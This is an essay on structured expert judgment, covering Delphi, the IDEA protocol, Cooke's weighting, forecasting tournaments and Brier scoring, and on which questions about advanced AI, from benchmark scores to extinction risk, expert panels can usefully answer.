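# Which questions about advanced AI suit structured expert judgment

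## What structured expert judgment is and what it competes with

Structured expert judgment means asking experts for numerical estimates through a fixed procedure and combining their answers by a stated rule. The estimates may be probabilities, dates or quantities, and collecting them is usually called elicitation. Ecologists, engineers and intelligence agencies use structured expert judgment when they have little data and cannot delay a decision. Governments, laboratories and researchers now use it for questions about artificial intelligence (AI).

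Questions about advanced AI differ greatly in how much an expert panel can help answer them. Examples include whether today's best AI model passes a given test, whether a named AI bill becomes law within a year, and whether AI causes human extinction by 2100.

When a test can answer a question about a model, running it is faster than asking a panel, which could only guess at the result. Panels are useful when measurements exist but nobody has put them together. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from its Survey of Adult Skills. Many AI benchmarks existed, but they covered narrow tasks and often allowed no comparison with people.

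Nobody can look up whether a pending bill will pass, but the record of earlier bills gives a starting estimate. A panel might improve on that estimate by pooling what its members know about the sponsors, the committee and the opposition. A year later, the organisers can check the outcome to see whether the panel helped.

There are no past cases of human extinction to count, and forecasts of it can't be checked early. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says no scientific way exists to determine the odds, and adds that some people who quote a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. Experts still give numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked 169 experts and skilled forecasters about threats to humanity, as it recounts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential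 risk forecasting tournament?* Such an exercise at least records what informed people believe and how much they disagree, but whether it also carries information about the world is disputed. Organisers often mix questions like these with ones that can be checked sooner. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked one panel both about an AI-caused catastrophe and about when a major government will restrict the release of a model.

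### How the formats work

In the simplest format, a one-shot survey, each expert answers a questionnaire alone and the organisers average the answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) require slightly more of a structured protocol. It must use more than one expert, avoid free round-table discussion, and ask questions whose answers someone could at least hypothetically check.

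The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) describes a typical exercise. Experts anonymously answer a questionnaire about, for example, the dates by which certain technologies will exist. The organisers send back the median (the middle answer) and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and invite everyone to revise. In later rounds, experts whose answers remain far from the median have to justify them. The organisers circulate a summary of the reasons, collect counter-arguments, and ask again. The median of the last round is the group's answer.

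All this is meant to avoid the faults of committees, where the person who talks most sways the result and members feel pressure to agree. Descriptions differ on how the process should end. Baret and colleagues write that the rounds continue until the experts reach consensus, whereas Dalkey did not particularly seek unanimity and expected some spread of opinion to remain. The difference matters because opinions converge during a Delphi exercise whether or not anyone can check them. On long-range technological questions, Dalkey could report only that opinions converged. A panel's agreement on a date for an AI milestone therefore does not show that the date is accurate.

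The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates and adds a discussion. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues used it with 76 participants in eight groups, who predicted 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, including turtle strandings and the commercial catch of coral trout. Each participant first investigated the question and privately gave a best guess with a lower and an upper bound. The participants then saw how their answers compared with the others', discussed the evidence and what the question meant, and privately made a second estimate. The researchers combined these second estimates by formula. Participants did not have to agree, whereas in the rival Sheffield method (SHELF) a facilitator leads the experts towards one shared answer.

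Other organisers weight experts by past accuracy. The best-known version is Cooke's Classical Model, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke. Experts answer the real questions along with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, and those who do well on the seeds get more weight. Experts in this format do not debate their estimates. Hanea and colleagues point out that the method assumes performance on the seeds predicts performance on the real questions, so the seeds must closely resemble the real questions. An organiser could probably find good seeds for next year's benchmark scores, but it is much harder to say what would serve as a seed question for human extinction.

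A forecasting tournament takes scoring further by using only questions that will resolve, meaning that their outcomes will become known and the organisers can score the forecasts. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) describe the tournaments that the research arm of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015 in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Five university groups competed on hundreds of questions, such as whether the gap between Spanish and German bond yields would rise. One group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers from around the world, many of whom could update their probabilities as often as they liked. It also tried prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of $0.60 implies a 60% chance.

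Each year, the project gave the title "superforecaster" to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and put them together in elite teams. Forecasters earn the title through a record of scored forecasts and don't need expertise in the subject. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, now sells superforecasters' predictions. It also gives the best performers on its public website the chance to join them, according to its page *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*.

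### Scoring and pooling

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives the AI bill an 80% chance and it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If it passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

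*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) uses that scale. Some studies, including *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), use a version that runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so the failed forecast above scores 1.28 and the coin-flipper 0.5. Comparing scores across studies requires knowing which scale each one used.

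The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore get worse scores on average, by their own estimate, if they exaggerate their confidence or report a probability closer to 50% than they believe.

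Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Hemming and colleagues apply the corresponding test to ranges, where an expert's 80% intervals should contain the true value in 8 cases out of 10. Judging calibration takes many resolved questions, so a single forecast about 2100 cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated. Calibration is also not enough, since an expert can give ranges that always contain the true value but are too wide to be useful.

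A base rate is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable cases. If 4 in every 100 comparable bills have become law, a rule that assigns 4% to every new bill, regardless of its contents, will be well calibrated as long as the pattern holds, and its average Brier score will be about 0.038. A panel that studied each bill closely and averaged 0.05 would do much better than a forecaster who always answers 50% and scores 0.25, but worse than the rule. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what simple alternatives would have scored on the same questions.

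Organisers then have to combine the forecasts into one. If five experts give the bill 2, 5, 10, 20 and 90%, the mean is about 25% and the median is 10%, because the 90% forecast raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, points out that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the group. This is a matter of arithmetic, so it holds even for a panel that knows nothing. The median is therefore a safer choice than an expert picked at random, but it may still be far from the truth.

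### The rivals

Looking up the answer or measuring it comes before convening an expert panel. Hanea and colleagues would turn to experts only when other data are insufficient or inappropriate and there is little chance to collect more. This condition can be hard to meet for AI, because an experiment lasting days or weeks can answer many questions about what a model can do today. But an experiment that would take five years is not an alternative to a panel if the decision is due next spring.

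On questions about the near future, structured expert judgment competes with trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past trend with a simple formula. The simplest version assumes that nothing will change. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts from its 2022 tournament against both, which is the right comparison because both methods take almost no effort.

Statistical models are a more elaborate alternative, but they need many comparable cases. The models that compete with a psychiatrist's predictions are built on data from thousands of patients. An analyst predicting how a civil war will spill over its borders has a history that, as Mellers and colleagues put it, "only unfolds once". Much of AI policy looks more like the civil war case. In practice, panels and models also overlap, since modellers often get their inputs from experts when they lack data.

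AI systems now compete with structured expert judgment. ForecastBench compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Epoch AI describes it as a continuously updated test built on events whose outcomes are still unknown. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company with a commercial interest in the question, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline dates from July 2024 and reflects people working largely alone.

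Planners can also make decisions without probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value outcomes. Planners may then list a range of futures and look for a measure that does tolerably well in most of them, or one that they can easily reverse. People who favour this approach claim that the decision does not require a forecast, not that they can forecast better than a panel.

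### Sorting the questions

Philip Tetlock, the political scientist who co-founded Good Judgment, and Dan Gardner tell forecasters in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015) to skip "clocklike" questions, where simple rules of thumb get close to the answer, and "cloudlike" ones, where "even fancy statistical models can't beat the dart-throwing chimp". Effort helps most on questions of middling difficulty.

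Tetlock and Gardner use the American presidency as an example. In 2015 they thought it impossible to forecast the winner of the 2028 election, just as nobody in 1940 could have named Dwight Eisenhower, then an unknown colonel, as the winner in 1952. They had modest confidence about the 2016 election, then about 20 months away, because forecasters could narrow the field. So a question can become more predictable as its date approaches. Tetlock and Gardner concede that people usually discover how unpredictable something is only after trying to predict it. They warn against both neglecting what is predictable and spending effort on what is not, but they give no test for telling in advance which error one is about to make.

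Three groups follow from this advice, with some tightening:

- A settled question is one that a record, a measurement or a simple rule such as a trend answers at least as well as a panel would.
- A middle-band question is one on which pooled judgment does better than simple rules and nobody can get a measurement in time.
- An unknowable question is one on which no available evidence lets an informed panel beat an uninformed guess, or shows whether it has.

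Dalkey made a similar distinction in 1969 between knowledge, opinion and speculation, but he sorted claims by the evidence behind them and admitted that he had only a rough feeling for the scale. The grouping here depends on which method performs better, which researchers can sometimes test. The last clause, about showing whether a panel has beaten a guess, goes beyond Tetlock and Gardner. A panel might know something about a distant event but be unable to prove it to the official deciding whether to rely on the panel's judgment.

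By these definitions, the result of a test on today's model is settled. The bill belongs in the middle band if panels forecast more accurately than the record of comparable bills does, but someone has to show that they do. Extinction by 2100 looks unknowable, at least in the sense that we have no way to check forecasts of it. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to look for an indirect check, by asking whether people who are accurate about the near future hold distinctive views on the far future.

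Questions of value belong to none of the groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a trade-press report on a recent Delphi study, notes that many risk frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Whether the chance is 10% is a question of fact, however hard to answer, but whether people should tolerate it depends on what they would give up to avoid it, and no outcome will resolve that. Organisers can still run the procedure on such questions, and some have asked managers to divide 100 points among a company's objectives. Dalkey thought this workable but doubted that anyone could call the result accurate. He also noted some evidence that people stating personal values hardly change their answers after seeing the rest of the group's.

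## Theory: when expert judgment can carry information

Tetlock and Gardner's advice to concentrate on questions of moderate difficulty helps only people who can recognise those questions in advance. Psychologists have approached this problem by studying where experience improves professionals' judgment and where it only makes them more confident.

### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things people can observe and what happens afterwards. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice with fast, clear feedback. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree about experts, since Klein had spent much of his career studying fire commanders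 and other professionals whose quick judgments were often excellent, while many of Kahneman's experiments had found that people's intuitions were often wrong.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but interviewers eventually identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders also get plenty of feedback, but they have no comparable cues to learn, because the price of a stock already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his hunches seem accurate.

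Kahneman and Klein say that long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual stock prices are made in "zero-validity" environments, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They cite Tetlock's research, in which highly educated specialists did no better at such political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They also ask what the 20th century would have looked like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

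Simple formulas do well in some environments where experts struggle. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas beat human judges in 63, tied in 65 and lost in 8. Formulas can detect weak cues and apply them consistently, while people often judge the same case differently on different days. Formulas also do better when the environment is so regular that people err only through lapses of attention. But a formula can become obsolete when conditions change, as they do quickly in AI.

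In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the professions and found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. He attributed the difference to their tasks. Experts do well when they judge things that stay the same, when problems recur and can be split into parts, and when they get feedback. They do badly when they have to predict human behaviour or when the situation keeps changing. Earlier researchers had disagreed about experts partly because some studied clinical psychologists and others physicists. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

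Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. It probably applies to AI panels too. A researcher who trains models may learn within weeks whether a change to the training worked, and can get good at predicting such results. The same researcher gets almost no feedback on predictions about when AI will replace most lawyers or how a government would respond to an AI accident. Success at the short-term predictions can still make the researcher confident about the long-term ones, but that confidence is weak evidence of accuracy. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later applied these criteria to predictions of human-level AI.

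The two conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Members of a well-run panel look up base rates, write down reasons and revise their estimates, so a panel may do better than its members' intuitions. But more careful thinking will not help if nothing observable today is related to the outcome.

### Could a clairvoyant answer the question?

Some questions are unsuitable for a panel because their meaning is unclear. A question passes the clairvoyance test if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) admit that they failed this test on some of their questions by not defining clearly enough what makes a country a formally declared nuclear power. They rescored the forecasts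 under different rulings to see how much the ambiguity mattered.

A clairvoyant could not answer "Will AI reach human level by 2035?" without first asking which humans, which tasks, whether physical work counts and at what cost. Two panellists who expect the same future might answer 20% and 80% because they interpret the question differently, and their average of 50% would not be a forecast of any defined event. A question is clear enough if it names a benchmark, a score, a test setup, a deadline and the organisation whose published result will decide it. This precision may make the question less relevant, since a legislator probably cares about whether AI can do a lawyer's job and not about its score on a law exam.

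A question can pass the test without being predictable. For example, "Who will be president of the United States in 2061?" is clear but unpredictable. "Will humans be extinct by 2100?" is also clear, but adding "because of AI" makes it less so. A clairvoyant who foresaw extinction through a war that people started and autonomous weapons made much worse would have to ask whether that counts as "because of AI."

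### Grids that match methods to kinds of ignorance

A clear question still needs a suitable method. Ian Lustick, a political scientist, and Philip Tetlock classify problems by the strength of the available theory and the richness of the data. Lustick and Tetlock (2021), in *The simulation manifesto*, are concerned with geopolitics, but AI questions fit into all four cells:

| | Rich data | Sparse data |
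|---|---|---|
| Strong theory | How long will a training run of known size take on a given set of chips? | How fast would a new kind of AI-written computer worm spread through hospital networks? |
| Weak theory | What will the best model score next year on a benchmark with a long record? | Will AI systems far more capable than people accept correction from them? |

Engineers can calculate the length of the training run from the number of operations and the speed of the chips, then check the method against earlier runs. The benchmark has a long record of scores, but no accepted theory explains how fast they rise, so the obvious method is to extend the trend. A panel might improve on that forecast if its members know something that past scores do not reflect, such as a new training method.

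The worm has few precedents, but researchers understand fairly well how things spread through networks and could simulate an outbreak. Lustick and Tetlock argue that people cannot anticipate rare, high-impact events such as sneak attacks and pandemics from data alone. They want simulations, built on theories of cause and effect, that replay history with different starting conditions and chance events. Experts could supply the inputs. The question about correction has neither an established theory nor past cases, so a simulation of it would mostly reproduce its designers' assumptions.

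*Reaction* (2021), which criticises the manifesto, also argues that if an outbreak gets out of control in 30% of simulated runs, the real chance is not necessarily 30%, because that share depends on which inputs the modellers chose to sample. It proposes judging models by how useful they are for planning. Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasts and decisions*, similarly think that better decisions are the right measure when forecasting becomes very difficult.

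*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* offers a simpler ranking of questions. Elections and economic indicators are in the middle, where pooled forecasts are valuable. Emerging technologies and their effects on society are at the bottom, because experts disagree even about what causes what. This seems right for many questions about AI but too coarse for the subject as a whole, as the examples of the training run and the benchmark show.

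*Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010) divides problems differently, by whether experts know what could happen and whether they know how likely it is. Stirling calls a problem risk when they know both, and ordinary statistics work there. An example is how many wrong answers a bank's chatbot will give next month, with the same customers and the same software. He calls it uncertainty when the possible outcomes are clear but the probabilities are not. Whether a foreign state will steal a leading laboratory's model by 2030 might belong here. For such problems, Stirling would have experts set out optimistic and pessimistic interpretations separately, each with its assumptions.

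Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about which outcomes matter or how to frame the choice. People who ask whether AI tutors are good for schoolchildren may care about exam results, attention spans or friendships, and may compare the AI tutor with a human tutor or with no tutor. For such questions, Stirling recommends methods that show how the ranking of the options changes with the framing. Under ignorance, people do not know what could happen. Nobody can yet list all the harms that might come from growing up with AI companions, just as people once didn't realize that some apparently harmless chemicals were damaging the ozone layer. Here Stirling would ask how easily society could reverse course.

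His main worry is that a single answer from a group of experts hides their disagreement. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave very narrow uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A median of the 63 would look precise and hide these differences. This is a good reason for a panel to publish the range of its members' answers and their reasons, but not a reason to withhold probabilities.

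Roger Cooke, whose method weights experts by their answers to seed questions, objects to how people use such distinctions. He says they frequently invoke "deep uncertainty" to rule out quantification. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) argues that the economist Frank Knight, to whom the idea of unmeasurable uncertainty is often traced, meant subjective probability and hoped for a scientific way to quantify it. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, the philosopher Dominic Roser goes further and argues that decision-makers should use even poorly supported probabilities if they have no better ones.

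Cooke and Roser give reasons to ask for a number, but those reasons do not show that the number will be accurate. Classifying the theft question under uncertainty also does not prove that a panel would do no better than a guess. If panels forecast smaller security breaches within a year well, that would be some reason to listen to them about the larger theft. The grids help an organiser choose a method to try, but only scored forecasts can show whether it works.

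### What pooling removes and what it leaves

Suppose that *n* forecasters estimate a quantity, such as next year's benchmark score. Their errors average zero over many questions, and each forecaster's errors have variance *s*², the average squared error. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two forecasters, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Taking the mean divides this total by *n*², so the variance of the mean is

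*s*²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*).

If forecasters' errors are independent, averaging 30 forecasts reduces the error variance from *s*² to *s*²/30. If the errors have a correlation *r* of 0.3, the variance falls only to 0.32*s*², about the same as with three independent forecasters. Recruiting a thousand people would barely help, because the variance can never fall below *rs*². Finding people whose errors are less correlated helps much more. At a correlation of 0.1, 30 forecasters reduce the variance to 0.13*s*², about the same as nearly eight independent ones. The formula assumes equal skill and equal weights, while *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) sets out a more general model in which both can vary.

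Professional economists seem to have highly correlated errors. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) examines the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of forecasters. A randomly chosen forecaster missed by 22% on average, compared with about 20% for the pooled forecast. If typical error scales roughly as the square root of variance, pooling removed only about a sixth of the variance. The most accurate forecaster in each round missed by 15%, but nobody could have identified that person beforehand. A standard statistical formula that extends a series from its own past missed by 31%. The economists therefore had information that this formula could not capture, even though pooling their forecasts added little.

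People can also pool the forecasts of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent ones. All three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

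Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but this may exaggerate the difference. On a yes-or-no question, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two people who answer 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors even though they share no bias towards "yes" or "no". Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that were hard to predict. For the same reason, pooling forecasts helps little in a zero-validity environment, where everyone misses the same surprise.

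Averaging can waste information, too. Suppose the base rate of an event is 10%, and three forecasters each hold a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. Their average is 20%, but if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, someone who knew all three should estimate about 56%. Tetlock and colleagues note that simple averaging is enough when forecasters disagree because of random noise, but not when they know different things. In that case, they recommend formulas that account for how far each forecaster has moved from the base rate. Discussion can also spread the evidence, though it may spread one person's mistake too and so raise *r*.

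### A panel against a trend

The formula above assumes that errors average zero. If every panel member underestimates progress by 12 points, their average is also 12 points too low, however many members the panel has. Forecasters have shared this kind of error by underestimating AI progress.

The expected squared error of a forecast is its bias squared plus its variance. If a panel predicts next year's benchmark score with a bias of 12 points and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4, its expected squared error is 12² + 4² = 160. A trend line with a bias of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 has an expected squared error of 5² + 10² = 125, which is lower even though its forecasts vary much more. Enlarging the panel cannot change that, because its bias alone contributes 144.

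If the trend breaks, perhaps because developers run out of some kind of training data, the trend forecast's bias might become 20. Its score is then 20² + 10² = 500, which is much worse than the panel's. With these figures, the panel is better on average if the chance of a break is more than about 9%. But this assumes that the panel's bias stays at 12 when the trend breaks. Panellists who had implicitly extended the same trend would be wrong too.

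An organiser can also average the two forecasts. In a normal year, if both err in the same direction and their random errors are independent, the average has a bias of 8.5 and a variance of 29. It scores about 101, better than either the panel or the trend alone. So a panel can be worth convening even when it is less accurate than the trend, provided that its errors differ enough from the trend's.

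### Skill without feedback, and practice without skill

Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", which goes beyond the research they cite. Tetlock's original study mostly covered the next one to five years, and Tetlock and colleagues write that it had no data directly about longer forecasts. They concede that the study's experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

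Tetlock also tested longer-range forecasts in a small side project. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 the outcomes were known, and specialists had predicted nuclear proliferation better than generalists, but not border changes. None of them could have practised 25-year forecasts with regular feedback, so knowledge of the subject seems to have partly made up for the lack of such practice on at least one topic.

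Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise and little time for forecasters to think. They also chose slow-moving outcomes with known causes to give the forecasters a fair chance. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 increased the specialists' lead, but rescoring them as if a nuclear war had happened eliminated it. The result casts doubt on the claim that all long-range political forecasting is impossible, but it offers little support for 25-year forecasts about AI. Proliferation specialists could study decades of national weapons programmes, while nobody has a comparable history of highly capable AI.

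Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had shown no advantage in the shorter forecasts. This evidence covers only two topics, but organisers of AI panels might still find it useful to test whether AI specialists beat generalists at one- or two-year forecasts before asking them for twenty-year ones.

Practice and feedback do not guarantee skill either. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet the scouts often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance.

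Some experimental evidence supports the idea that experts help most on moderately structured problems. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* starts from the hypothesis that experts' lead over novices is largest on these problems and smallest at both extremes. On a moderately ill-structured problem, experts used fewer but more revealing pieces of information than novices and made more accurate judgments, though outperforming novices is an easier test than outperforming a trend.

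Researchers have collected much less evidence about the cases where panels seem most necessary. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of methods for combining expert forecasts, finds that most articles did not evaluate their methods because there were no true answers to check the results against. Many researchers still recommend using experts when data are sparse or changing quickly. They may be right, but the recommendation is hard to test when data are sparse.

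Without known outcomes, organisers can at least check whether forecasters are consistent. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes Weiss and Shanteau's account of expertise, which looks at whether people treat similar problems similarly and different ones differently. Organisers can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. A forecaster who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, independently of other years, should put the chance over a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues warn that some people average the yearly risks and answer 1%, while others add them and answer 100%. These checks catch careless forecasters, but someone with a mistaken theory of AI could still pass them all.

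Forecasting tournaments score people against real outcomes, but only on some kinds of question. The essayist Nassim Taleb and others accused the superforecasting researchers of passing off tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that this was never the goal. They wanted to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that would resolve quickly.

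## Forecasting tournaments on world events

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from specialists in world politics and economics, on questions inside and outside their own fields. He scored the forecasts against what happened and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The book's findings were more mixed than people suggest when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that experts cannot predict politics.

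### What the experts failed to beat

Every question had a fixed set of answers that covered all the possibilities. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives two typical examples: whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years, and whether the majority party in a stable democracy would have lost, kept or strengthened its majority after the next two elections. Random guessing among three options is right a third of the time on average, so Tetlock knew how well chance would do.

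Chance is a weak benchmark, though, and Tetlock's experts had trouble beating stronger ones, namely base rates and well-educated people from other fields. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and they deny that the study showed that experts were no better than dart-throwing chimps. They cite a 2012 *New York Times* article titled "Political scientists are lousy forecasters" and a 2016 newspaper column by the British politician Michael Gove.

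Expert accuracy in the book declined towards chance over longer time horizons, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the kind of outcome. Some people also cite the book for the claim that accuracy declines to chance about five years out. But Open Philanthropy found a smaller gap between short-term forecasts (one to two years) and long-term ones (mostly three to five) than it had assumed on first hearing that claim.

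### What the Good Judgment Project added

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had better conditions because most of their questions resolved within one to six months, which gave them regular feedback. The project also tested ways to improve accuracy, and Tetlock and colleagues estimated gains of 8 to 12% from training and 25 to 40% from selecting superforecasters. If the average Brier score were 0.20, training would reduce it to about 0.18 and selection to between 0.12 and 0.15.

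Selection therefore looks much more powerful than training, but it is harder to use. Organisers can train people before the first question, but they have to score many forecasts before they can select the best forecasters. Superforecasters also worked in elite teams, so some of their advantage may have come from their teammates. Good Judgment says it knows of no stronger evidence that teams outperform individuals than the project's randomised trials.

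The project's pooling formulas gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good track records. They then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, because each forecaster might have evidence that the others lacked.

An AI panel could adopt the training, the teams and the formulas immediately. To select its members, it would need people with a record on similar questions, and it is not obvious whether they would be superforecasters or AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

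### Forecasts over 25 years

Many AI questions have horizons of decades, and there are few good records of forecasts made that far ahead. Open Philanthropy looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just wide use of several ordinary ones. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and researchers usually had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with.

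Tetlock's side project on nuclear weapons and borders avoids most of these problems, though it is very small. In 1988 he questioned 13 people and counted four as proliferation specialists because they said that much of their career had involved studying nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997 he questioned 34 people and counted 11 as proliferation specialists and nine as border specialists, this time because they had written about the subject.

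The forecasters considered 21 possible nuclear powers each year, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden. A declaration counted only if a test explosion backed it. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. About 65% of all answers were zero.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those on Sudan and on Russia and Ukraine. The table gives the Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues calculated after the 25 years ended. The base-rate rule assigns every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed, and nobody could have known that share at the time.

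| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Others | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, all | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
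| Borders, all | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

On nuclear weapons, both groups were well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came mainly from distinguishing the countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers within 25 years from those that would not. Specialists gave the countries that did so an average probability of 72%, while the others gave them 52%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than the others did to the remaining countries. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage, although both groups beat the base-rate rule.

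Forecasters' error grew about 2.5 times faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons. Some growth is expected on any topic, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, and forecasters can score well on rare events simply by giving low probabilities. The base-rate rule's error, which is a measure of this effect, rose by 0.08 between the 5-year and 25-year questions on both topics. The proliferation specialists' error rose by only 0.03, and the border forecasters' by 0.09. The proliferation specialists' lead over the rule therefore grew with time, while the border forecasters' lead shrank.

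The subject of a forecast seems to have mattered more than how far ahead the date was. The specialists' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons even scored slightly better than anyone's 5-year forecasts about borders, although a similar share of cases changed (12% and 10%). A distant date alone is therefore not enough reason to reject a question about AI. The supply of computer chips in ten years might be easier to forecast than which governments will cooperate on AI in two.

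Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons were easier to forecast because the engineering needed to build them is much better understood than the politics of secession. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested a weapon nine years later.

They also think a short checklist might reproduce most of what the specialists did. It would cover whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. If such a checklist works, it is almost a simple rule, but someone in 1997 had to know which questions to include. AI experts might likewise be most useful for choosing the variables.

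These results rest on very few events. Only three countries changed status, and the study counts Pakistan and North Korea twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The difference between specialists and others on nuclear weapons is statistically significant, but the test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, even though Pakistan within 10 years and Pakistan within 25 years, for example, are hardly separate events.

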